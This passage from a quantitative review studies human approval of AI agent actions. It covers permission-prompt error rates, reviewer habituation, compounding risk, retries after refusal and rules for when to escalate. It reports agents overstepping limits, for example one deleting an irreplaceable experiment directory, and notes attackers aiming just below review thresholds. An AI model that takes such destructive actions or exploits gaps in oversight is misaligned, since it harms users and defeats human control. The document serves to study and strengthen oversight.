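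Each volunteer used one of four displays. Those who saw a conventional prompt, a short description of the action, approved 55% of harmful requests and 92% of safe ones. The second display showed the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in one sentence: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent would now send it to the auditor. Volunteers who saw this display approved 24% of harmful requests and 86% of safe ones.

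In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the day's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action together let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%) and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

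The published counts are enough to calculate d′ and c for both experiments. Anthropic's row relies on the borrowed 3%.

| | Share of requests that were harmful | m | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 55% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Same, exact details of the action | 50% | 43% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Same, details, instructions and log | 50% | 33% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
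| Same, combined consequence | 50% | 24% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 40% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic, planted command | One per session | 86% | About 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |

In the first four rows, better displays made people better at telling harmful requests from safe ones and also more inclined to refuse requests in general. If they had only become more inclined to refuse, the volunteers who caught 76% of harmful requests would have refused 29% of safe ones, twice the share they actually refused. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Hossain and colleagues estimate that combining the same facts into one statement, instead of listing them in a log, cut the miss rate by a further 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt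 and 33 seconds with the combined consequence statement.

Approvers will miss dangerous actions, however hard they try, when the prompt leaves out the relevant facts. This also happens outside laboratories. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Yan's 40% miss rate depends heavily on what counts as harmful. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that few people would mind, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call lowers the miss rate to 32%.

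A browser game provides much more data, but under less controlled conditions. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) covers 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The rest of those who caught every threat did so partly by blocking commands indiscriminately. Another 7% of players approved every command.

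Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase the whole disk, but 35% of those that went outside the task, such as by reading stored passwords for a cloud service. They approved "npm run analyze" 65% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and players approved it even though the agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address. Players also blocked harmless commands that looked alarming. They stopped the agent from deleting old build files 45% of the time and from switching to a company's internal software source 59% of the time.

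Players in the game caught 88% of obviously destructive commands, while testers in Anthropic's trial caught 14% of clearly dangerous ones. The commands and the people differed, so the gap has no single cause, but the players knew that threats were coming, and about a third of the commands they saw were threats. Many of Anthropic's testers would probably have recognized the danger if they had been looking for it.

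After falling over the first few commands, misses also rose towards the end of a game, regardless of how many commands the player got through. The game is probably too short for fatigue to explain the rise. scalex.dev suggests that players may have rushed as time ran out.

### Rising approval in code review

Approval rates are much easier to collect than miss rates because nobody has to establish which actions were harmful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses approval rates to study how people review code written by agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain software. Reviewers there decide whether to accept pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, with 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025, and compared the earlier and later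 parts of each person's record.

The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. When the researchers divided reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Over the same range, comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%.

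Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, with reviewers inspecting agents' code less closely as they got used to it. The rival explanation is that the agents had earned more trust. The agents received updates during the period, and if their code improved, careful reviewers should have approved more of it. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the code improved.

As with permission prompts, the approval rate cannot settle this, because it depends on the base rate as well as on both error rates:

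approval rate = q·m + (1 − q)·(1 − f).

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all pull requests should be refused, and that reviewers approve 10% of the bad ones and 50% of the good ones. Their overall approval rate is 30%. It rises to about 37% if the share of bad pull requests falls to 33% and reviewers stay as careful as before. It also rises to about 37% if the share of bad pull requests stays at 50% but reviewers approve 24% of them instead of 10%.

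The researchers give several reasons of varying strength for favoring habituation as the explanation. People whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most, but better code would produce the same correlation because it leaves less to comment on. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell during the period, which rules out a general drift towards leniency but not an improvement in agents' code. The size of agents' pull requests hardly changed, but that is weak evidence about their quality.

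Approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it tracked the date. This is stronger evidence, because improvements in the agents should follow the date, but it is not decisive. Each reviewer's experience grows over time, so experience and date are hard to separate, and experienced reviewers may have learned which jobs to give an agent.

Reviewing a pull request differs from answering a permission prompt in other ways. Reviewers can comment without approving or requesting changes, and most reviews in the data were comments of this kind, so a 30% approval rate does not mean a 70% refusal rate. Reviewers also have hours or days to respond. The median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so reviewers may not have spent longer reading.

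### Confident misses

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI agent's code so they knew which code was wrong. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

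Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects and left the other 43 in the code they handed over, a miss rate of 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so asking approvers how sure they are would have exposed few of these misses.

This 61% measures something different from m in Anthropic's trial. Participants judged finished code, which they could run, test and rewrite, and they succeeded by repairing the defect instead of pressing "deny". In four cases they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. Counting those as caught lowers the miss rate to 55%. The researchers did not focus on how often people doubted correct code, so d′ can't be calculated from their results.

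In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, so the misses rarely came from simply clicking through. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. Forty cases included a check aimed at a specific requirement, and 35 of those produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those 35, participants had the evidence but did not understand what it meant.

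In one billing task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total, but the agent's code ignored them. A sensible check, such as a test with a cancelled charge, would miss the error. Finding it would require a test that included a refund or a close reading of the code. An approver facing a permission prompt usually has less time than these participants and no way to run such a test.

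Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the groups had only six and seven people. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for part of that gain. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks after this feedback, but more of the checks led them to recognize the defect.

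Participants may have missed more defects here because the stakes were low, as in Anthropic's trial. One participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks did not seem to matter. The overall rate also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since participants fixed 8% of them in one task and 75% in another.

An obvious failure seems to have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If scrutiny does fade that fast, the approver in the running example would find it hard to stay careful, because they see an average of 199 safe actions for every harmful one.

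## How does a small miss rate add up over a long run?

The longer an agent works, the more chances it has to propose something harmful and the more chances the approver has to miss it. The simplest model treats every decision as independent. Suppose each action is harmful with probability q and the approver approves each harmful one with probability m, whatever happened earlier in the run. Then each action has a probability of q·m of being both harmful and approved. Over N actions, the expected number of harmful actions carried out is N·q·m, as before. For a run to contain none, all N actions must avoid that outcome, so the probability of at least one is

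1 − (1 − qm)^N.

When qm is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Nqm).

In the running example (N = 1,000, q = 0.5%), an agent with no gate carries out five harmful actions on average, and the probability of at least one is 99%. An approver with m = 20% reduces the expected number to one and the probability to 63%. Catching four fifths of the harmful actions therefore cuts the expected harm by four fifths, but cuts the probability of any harm by only about a third.

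An operator who wants to keep that probability at or below a limit r can solve for the largest tolerable miss rate:

m = [1 − (1 − r)^(1/N)] / q.

For r = 5%, this is roughly 0.051/(N·q), so a run ten times as long requires a miss rate a tenth as large. The table shows the result for q = 0.5%. The last column comes from applying the signal detection formulas to an approver as sensitive as the one in the running example (d′ ≈ 2.5). That approver can lower m only by refusing more safe actions.

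| Actions in the run (N) | Chance of at least one harmful action at m = 20% | Largest m that keeps the chance at 5% | Safe actions refused at that m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 100% (no gate needed) | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 43% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% | 72% |

In the running example, the approver could miss at most about 1% of harmful actions. The lowest miss rate in the agent experiments described above was 24%, among volunteers who knew they were judging requests and saw the best display.

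False rejects add up in the same way. The chance that an approver wrongly stops none of N safe actions is (1 − f)^N. At f = 5%, it drops below one half after 14 actions and is under 1% after 100. Keeping the chance of any wrongful stop at 5% over 1,000 safe actions would require an f of 0.005%. An approver who met both that target and the 1% target for m would need a d′ of about 6.2. The false-reject target matters most when a refusal ends the task. If the agent can find another route, the expected number of wrongful refusals, N·(1 − q)·f, is a better measure of the disruption.

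In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to the agent's own work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of getting 69 steps in a row right. They treat this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can affect the next. Both complications also arise at an approval gate.

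### Misses that come together

Suppose a run contains exactly five harmful actions and the approver misses 20% of harmful actions on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The earlier figure of 63% is lower because the number of harmful actions varied around five in that calculation. Suppose instead that the approver reads every prompt carefully in 80% of runs and catches everything, but clicks through the other 20% of runs and catches nothing. The chance of at least one miss is then only 20%.

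Expected harm is the same in both cases, at one harmful action approved per run. The approver who misses either all five harmful actions or none has fewer runs with a miss, but approves all five in each of those runs.

Milder variation in m has a smaller effect. If m is 2% in half of the runs and 38% in the other half, the average is still 20% and the chance of at least one miss is 50%. The independent formula always overstates this chance when m differs between runs but stays constant within each run, because (1 − m)^5 is a convex function of m. Other kinds of dependence can make the formula understate it. An approver who missed exactly one of the five in every run would also average 20%, but the chance of at least one miss would be 100%.

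Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how one human error affects the next. The standard method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. An analyst first estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task considered alone, then chooses one of five levels of dependence on the previous task. Each level has a formula that gives the probability of failing the task after failing the previous one.

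The table applies these formulas to the five harmful actions, with m as the basic failure probability. After a catch, THERP uses the same formulas with the catch rate in place of m. At high dependence, for example, an approver who has just caught one harmful action has a 90% chance of catching the next.

| Level of dependence | Chance of a miss straight after a miss | Same, at m = 20% | At least one miss in five | All five missed |
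|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| Low | (1 + 19m)/20 | 24% | 66% | 0.07% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m)/7 | 31% | 62% | 0.2% |
| High | (1 + m)/2 | 60% | 48% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Every row has the same expected number of misses, one. Low and moderate dependence hardly change the chance of at least one miss, so the independent formula is a fair approximation unless the approver's errors are strongly linked.

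Dependence matters far more when an operator relies on two people to check the same action. Suppose a second approver checks everything the first one approves and also has m = 20% when working alone. If their errors are independent, only 4% of harmful actions get past both, and the probability that at least one gets through in the running example falls from 63% to 18%. At high dependence, the second approver misses 60% of what the first one missed, so 12% get through and the probability is 45%. The second approver also adds false rejects, so f rises from 5% to almost 10% if the two approvers' false rejects are independent.

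In an example from Swain and Guttmann, three tasks have basic error rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. If dependence is low between the first two and high between the last two, the chance of failing all three is about 27 in a million. Multiplying the basic rates gives 0.015 in a million, a figure they call "unbelievably low" for most human activities.

They advise assuming more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or place, or when the people involved have similar training, status and responsibilities. They illustrate the levels of dependence with someone checking their own tax return. If the person adds up a column of figures again in the same order, the two attempts have high dependence, and adding in the opposite direction lowers it. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but the person is still likely to misread an ambiguous instruction the same way. By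 the same reasoning, a second approver who sees the same uninformative prompt may add little protection, even if the two approvers never speak to each other.

The numbers in the formulas are judgments. Swain and Guttmann chose them because they gave believable answers for nuclear plants, and they presented them as interim values. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than four decades. They show that all five formulas have the form

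a + (1 − a)·m,

where a is the degree of dependence: 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. They then estimated a from errors by student operators in a simulated reactor start-up. Across eight pairs of actions, it ranged from 20% to 100%, well above THERP's low and moderate levels. But each pair rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. Every pair they list also had at least one joint failure, and a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero. An operator of an approval gate could use the same method on planted test actions, by comparing how often approvers miss a second one after missing the first.

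### When the agent asks again

The formulas so far treat a refusal as final. An agent may instead propose the same action again, perhaps because it still needs the result or has interpreted the refusal as a temporary failure. Let ρ be the probability that it does so after each refusal, and suppose the approver judges every request afresh with the same m. A harmful action eventually gets approval either on the first request, with probability m, or after a refusal and a repeat, with probability (1 − m)ρ times the chance of eventual approval from there. If A is the chance of eventual approval, then A = m + (1 − m)ρA, which gives

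A = m / (1 − (1 − m)ρ).

If the approver mistakenly allows 10% of harmful requests (m = 10%) and the agent asks again after 80% of refusals (ρ = 80%), 36% of harmful actions eventually run (A = 36%). If the agent always asks again (ρ = 100%), every harmful action eventually runs unless m is exactly zero.

A cap on repeats limits the damage. If the agent may repeat a request at most K times, the chance of eventual approval is

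A = m × [1 − ((1 − m)ρ)^(K+1)] / [1 − (1 − m)ρ].

With m = 10% and ρ = 80%, capping repeats at one lowers A from 36% to 17%, and capping them at two lowers it to 22%.

Repeats also help, because they give the approver a chance to correct false rejects. The next table shows both effects in the running example, with ρ = 80%.

| Repeats allowed | Harmful actions eventually approved | Safe actions never approved | Chance of at least one harmful action in the run |
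|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 63% |
| One | 33% | 1.2% | 81% |
| Two | 41% | 1.0% | 87% |
| Unlimited | 56% | 1.0% | 94% |

The first repeat recovers nearly all the safe actions that repeats can recover. Later repeats mostly let harmful actions through, so an operator who allows repeats has little reason to allow more than one.

Real approvers probably don't judge each request independently. One who remembers refusing an action may refuse it again for the same reason, which would make A lower than the formula gives. Another may assume that a repeated request must be important, or give in to make the prompts stop, which would make A higher. The agent may also try a different command with the same effect, which a rule that counts only identical requests would not count.

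*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm follows a refusal, using an automated gate in place of a person. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and harm meant carrying out an action that broke the sandbox's written policy. A second model scored each proposed action for risk. A "stopping gate" ends the run at the first action that scores above a threshold, while a "retry gate" refuses that action and lets the agent carry on.

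An operator can predict the effect of a new stopping gate fairly simply from records of the agent running without one. The operator finds the step at which the gate would have ended each run and counts only the harm before it, provided the log records when harm occurred. A retry gate is harder to assess because the agent's next move depends on a refusal that never happened in the logged runs. The logs therefore give only a range, from no run causing harm after its first refusal to every run doing so.

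One study tested two retry gates on a log of 7,200 runs. The first gate would have refused at least one action in 14% of runs, and the second, stricter one in 41%. For each run with a refusal, the study restored the sandbox to its state just before the refused action and let the agent continue from there. It then compared the resulting estimates with live tests of both gates.

| Share of runs with harm | First gate | Second gate |
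|---|---|---|
| No gate | 34% | 34% |
| Range from the log alone | 24–34% | 10–45% |
| Counting each refusal as the end of the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Restarting from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Treating refusals as final understated harm by 4.3 percentage points for the first gate and 6.5 for the second. What agents did after a refusal brought back about 43% of the harm that the first gate appeared to prevent, and 27% for the second. The researchers had decided in advance to approve a gate for deployment only if they could be confident that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%. Treating refusals as final would have led them to approve the first gate, which failed that rule in the live test.

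These results do not give a value for ρ, since an agent can do harm after a refusal without repeating the refused action. They also come from two fairly small open-weight models that were not trying to evade the gate. Telling an agent about the gate also changed its behaviour, and it gave up on tasks more often than predicted from the logs. Even so, the experiment shows that an operator who multiplies N, q and m from a log of single decisions can underestimate harm when the agent can continue after a refusal.

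### Risk that changes during a run

An agent's base rate may also change as it works. Wang and colleagues allow for this with a hazard, λ_t, which is the probability that the run fails at step t if it has not failed before. The chance of getting through N steps without a failure is then

(1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_N).

If "failure" means carrying out a harmful action, the hazard at an approval gate is the chance of failure at that step among runs that have stayed safe so far. It equals the base rate multiplied by the miss rate, both measured at that step in those runs. The miss rate may rise with load, as the results from Anthropic's testers suggest. The base rate rises if one mistake makes the agent more likely to make another.

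Wang and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a run that can be in three states: clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In the clean state, the agent has a 3% chance per step of making an error that contaminates its later work, such as adopting a false belief. In the contaminated state, it has a 5% chance per step of an irreversible failure, but it may also return to the clean state. If it never does, about 11% of runs get through 100 steps without an irreversible failure. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, about 64% do. The researchers chose the per-step probabilities for illustration and did not measure them.

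If this model also includes a human approver with m = 20% who reviews each action that would cause an irreversible failure, and a refusal leaves the agent contaminated, the 5% hazard falls to 1%. The share of runs that survive 100 steps rises from 11% to 53% without recovery, and from 64% to 90% with it. In this example, a good chance of recovery alone protects the run slightly better than the approver alone, and the two together work much better than either.

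Measurements support the idea that agents are more likely to make an error after a previous one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators judged the steps of agents working on software, computer-use and science tasks. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Of the runs with a mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% and never noticed their first mistake in 38.5%.

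Some of this clustering may reflect difficulty, since a hard task produces many errors even if none causes the next. Wang and colleagues say most of the evidence has this problem, but they also cite an experiment that avoids it. Sinha and colleagues placed wrong answers in a model's record of its earlier work, and its later accuracy fell.

If harmful actions cluster as mistakes do, an approver should become much more suspicious after seeing one. If the chance that the next action is harmful rose from 3.0% to 40.4%, as the chance of a mistake does in software engineering, the best criterion for an approver with d′ = 2 would fall by about 1.5 standard deviations under the cutoff formula. For the same average base rate, clustering also means that fewer runs contain any harmful actions, but those runs contain more of them.

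Wang and colleagues also examined why errors persist, using the complete records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original fault appeared at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the final failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to a suspected problem, they usually retried or changed the plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty belief or plan, so the error often returned in another form. Refusing an action at a gate also leaves the underlying fault in place unless the approver corrects the reason the agent proposed it.

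In the study, a language model classified 31 of the 95 failures as ones where human review could have helped, but it never rated human review as the most direct remedy. It classified 70 as ones where an independent judge could have helped by reading the evidence the agents had ignored. No human checked how consistently the model applied the categories, and nobody reran the agents with these controls in place. The sample contained only failed runs, nearly all of which had no effect on outside systems.

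More direct evidence on harm comes from a safety audit by Rahman and colleagues, which found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 runs. Most were destructive operations on files, data or databases, and none was necessary for the task. At the average run lengths they report, the base rate is roughly one unsafe action per 1,200 steps, or 0.08%. If unsafe actions were spread evenly at that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would have a 57% chance of executing at least one with no gate, and a 15% chance with an approver whose miss rate m is 20%. The estimate is rough because the audit relied on language models that often disagreed about what was unsafe, and because the tasks were benchmarks.

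Three quarters of the 65 actions were irreversible, so a later check could not have undone them. Agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases, so an approver who relied on the agent's explanation would rarely have been warned. A scan for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the actions. The failures were also hard to see afterwards, because the last step looked correct in 84% of failed software and computer-use runs.

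Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents were short of space or other resources. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. This destroyed the only copy of a long-running experiment and weeks of computation, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

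## Which actions are worth sending to the approver?

An operator can choose to show a person only some actions. A guard that estimates the action risk, p, can run, block or escalate each action, whichever has the lowest expected loss. The simplest version of this rule assumes that the guard's estimate is accurate and that the approver has the same error rates, m and f, for every action.

### Comparing three losses

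The expected losses are:

- run automatically: pL
- escalate: k + pmL + (1 − p)fB
- block: (1 − p)B

Running an action risks the full loss L, and blocking it risks losing B by refusing something safe. Escalating always costs one review, k, but leaves only a share m of the first risk and a share f of the second. Setting the escalation loss equal to each of the others gives the two ends of a band. Escalating beats running when

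p > (k + fB) / ((1 − m)L + fB),

and it beats blocking when

p < ((1 − f)B − k) / ((1 − f)B + mL).

Suppose L = 10,000, B = 20, k = 1 and f = 5%, so a harmful action is as bad as 10,000 reviews and a needless refusal is as bad as 20. The band runs from about 0.02% to 1.8% when m = 10%, but only from about 0.14% to 0.21% when m = 86%, the miss rate in Anthropic's trial. The table shows the expected losses at five levels of risk.

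| Action risk (p) | Run | Block | Escalate, m = 10% | Escalate, m = 86% | Best choice, m = 10% | Best choice, m = 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 20.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 | Run | Run |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | Escalate | Run |
| 0.2% | 20 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 19.2 | Escalate | Escalate |
| 1% | 100 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 88.0 | Escalate | Block |
| 5% | 500 | 19.0 | 52.0 | 432.0 | Block | Block |

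A weak approver narrows the band from both ends. At the lower end, a review prevents too little harm to be worth doing, so the guard should run the action without one. At the upper end, the approver would let through so many harmful actions that blocking is better, even though most of the blocked actions are safe.

Asking saves the most when running and blocking are equally bad, which happens at p = B/(L + B), or about 0.2% here. At that point the saving compared with either automatic choice is

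(1 − m − f) × LB/(L + B) − k.

The term 1 − m − f is the approver's catch rate minus their false reject rate, and it is zero for an approver who guesses. If the whole expression is negative, no action is worth escalating. In this example that happens once m exceeds about 90%.

The next table applies the same costs to error rates from the experiments described earlier.

| Approver | m | f | Band where asking is best | Largest saving per action |
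|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong approver in the example | 10% | 5% | 0.02–1.8% | 16.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, combined consequence | 24% | 14% | 0.05–0.67% | 11.4 |
| Same experiment, conventional prompt | 55% | 8% | 0.06–0.32% | 6.4 |
| Weak approver in the example | 86% | 5% | 0.14–0.21% | 0.8 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, if f is 3% | 95% | 3% | None | None |

The last row would have no band even if f had fallen to 0.5%. Volunteers took about twice as long to read the better display in the second row, but doubling k to 2 reduces that row's largest saving only to 10.4, so the extra reading time is worth it.

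The band also depends heavily on B. If blocking costs less than a review, because the agent can easily take another route, asking is never the best choice. If a refusal would ruin the whole task, so that B = 500, the band runs from 0.3% to 32% for the strong approver and from 1.8% to 5.2% for the weak one.

Raising L moves the band down instead of widening it. At L = 1,000,000 and B = 20, even the strong approver should see only actions with a risk between about 0.0002% and 0.02%, and the guard should block anything riskier. Under this rule, a high L is a reason to ask for approval only if the action is very likely to be safe, whereas official guidance recommends asking for approval for actions that could do serious damage.

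### Where the rule comes from

Long before AI agents, Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can leave a case unclassified. Researchers call this a "reject option", where "reject" means declining to classify the case, not refusing an action. In the form given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, so the system should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less.

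Chow's rule is a special case of the escalation band, in which the approver is perfect and both kinds of error are equally bad. Setting m = f = 0, L = B = 1 and k = c gives limits of c and 1 − c. If the penalty for declining to decide is 0.1, the system should decide for itself only when it is more than 90% sure. Agents need a different band because L is usually much larger than B and approvers make mistakes.

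In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, added the option of asking the user. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if not, so its expected value is a straight line when plotted against that probability. The best option at a given probability is the one with the highest line. The points where the lines cross give two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting.

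An approval gate has the same structure, with "block", "escalate" and "run" in place of those three options. Horvitz also let the thresholds depend on context. For instance, an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut's threshold for acting should then be higher. In an approval gate, a similar effect would raise k and narrow the band.

A more recent rule covers only the lower limit. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, considers software that reads amounts and account numbers from invoices and bank statements. A person should review a reading when its probability of being correct is below

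1 − r − k/L,

where r is the probability that an error remains after review. In the terms used here, the probability of being correct is 1 − p and r = pm. Substituting these gives

p > k / ((1 − m)L),

which is the lower limit of the band with f = 0. There is no upper limit because the software cannot block.

Both omissions matter for agents. In the worked case, fB equals k, so including false rejects doubles the lower limit. Without the option to block, the rule would also send an action with a 5% risk to the approver who misses 86% of harmful actions. The expected loss would be 432, compared with 19 for blocking. Lonkar's result is a theorem about expected loss, and the paper reports no data. It notes that a practical version may need to allow for queue delays and for errors that reviewers introduce.

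### When reviewer time is limited

If the band contains more actions than the approver has time to read, the operator should send the ones where asking saves the most. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) solve a simple case with a fixed number of reviews, a perfect reviewer and equal costs for both errors. In that case, the best items to review are those with p closest to 50%. With the costs in the worked example, the best actions to review are those with p near 0.2%, and the operator should never send the approver an action with p at 50%.

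Limiting the number of reviews has the same effect as raising k for each one. If k rises by 4, from 1 to 5, the strong approver's band narrows from 0.02–1.8% to about 0.07–1.4%. For the weak approver, any increase above 0.8 closes the band. When L varies between actions, the operator has to compare the savings from reviewing each action, because a 0.1% risk of losing a database may deserve attention more than a 2% risk of a bad file name.

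In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) calculate the burden of a review from the time other work spends waiting. In their model, AI drafts arrive at random and one team reviews them. Errors that the team misses come back later as extra work. Each minute spent on one draft delays the work queued behind it, and the delay grows steeply as the team approaches full capacity.

Let θ be the price of an hour of the team's attention, K the loss from an escaped error and κ the rate at which review reduces the remaining risk. For a draft with error risk p, the reviewer chooses a review time t to minimise

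θt + K·p·e^(−κt).

The first moment of review reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKp per hour. Review is therefore worth starting only if

p > θ/(κK).

Above that threshold, the best review time is ln(κKp/θ)/κ. The reviewer stops when the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold, so when time is more valuable (a higher θ), more drafts go unread and the rest are checked less carefully. Because θ also depends on how much time the team spends on review and rework, θ and the review times must be calculated together.

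In the worked example, when most drafts carry moderate warning signs, the price is 0.43 and the threshold is 10.6%. When risky drafts become more common, the price rises to 1.32 and the threshold to 32.9%, so a draft with a 20% risk no longer gets a review. For a draft with a 50% risk, the best review time falls from about 46 minutes to 13. Scrutiny of a given draft therefore falls as the work becomes more dangerous, even though the reviewer is neither tired nor careless. Thresholds that move with fatigue would add to this effect.

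The parameters are illustrative, and drafts below the threshold always go through. A guard that can block actions can also respond to congestion by lowering the upper limit of the band. Some risky actions would then wait or fail instead of running unread. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an attacker can aim just below a predictable threshold, and they suggest making some of the checks random.

Operators with several approvers also have to decide which approver reviews each action. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeCCaF. One model estimates whether a case is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each expert is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns cases in batches, within each person's capacity, to keep the expected cost of errors low. This avoids giving every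 case to the best expert, and it replaces a single m and f with predictions for each person and case. DeCCaF can learn from ordinary work records because it needs only one expert's answer per case.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications, about 1.1% of which were fraudulent. A screening model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and beat an earlier method that learns whom to ask in five of six scenarios. In one scenario with intermediate costs, the cost per 100 cases was 4.58 with the classifier alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.63 with the earlier method and 3.4 with DeCCaF.

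In the sixth scenario, which penalized wrongful refusals very lightly, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, and its predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. The test also fixed each analyst's share of the work in advance, so it measured the value of matching cases to analysts, but not of deciding how many to send. Real analysts may be harder to predict than simulated ones. Alves and colleagues add that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and so appear to perform worse, and they suggest giving every analyst some random cases for a fair comparison.

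### Choosing among more than three options

Agents often have cheaper safeguards than a person. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe a controller that chooses among six responses to each proposed action: run it directly, verify it automatically, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, request approval, or abstain. It estimates the probability that the action is wrong and the seriousness of the consequences on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the two to get the expected harm, then picks the response that minimises

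(share of failures that remain) × (expected harm) + (cost of the response).

The share of failures that remain after a check corresponds to m. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is 42% after verification, 15% after a sandbox trial and 4% after approval. Reversibility limits the choice of check, because a sandbox is available only for reversible changes and approval only for irreversible actions with serious consequences. So even if a harmless search and a large transfer are equally likely to fail, the search may run directly while the transfer goes to a person for approval.

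The researchers simulated 20 sets of 6,000 runs, with 20 actions in each run. They counted a run as harmful if at least one failed action had a consequence of 0.45 or more. All the rules in the table except the first used the same amount of computation.

| How the system chose which actions to scrutinise | Harmful runs | Actions sent for approval |
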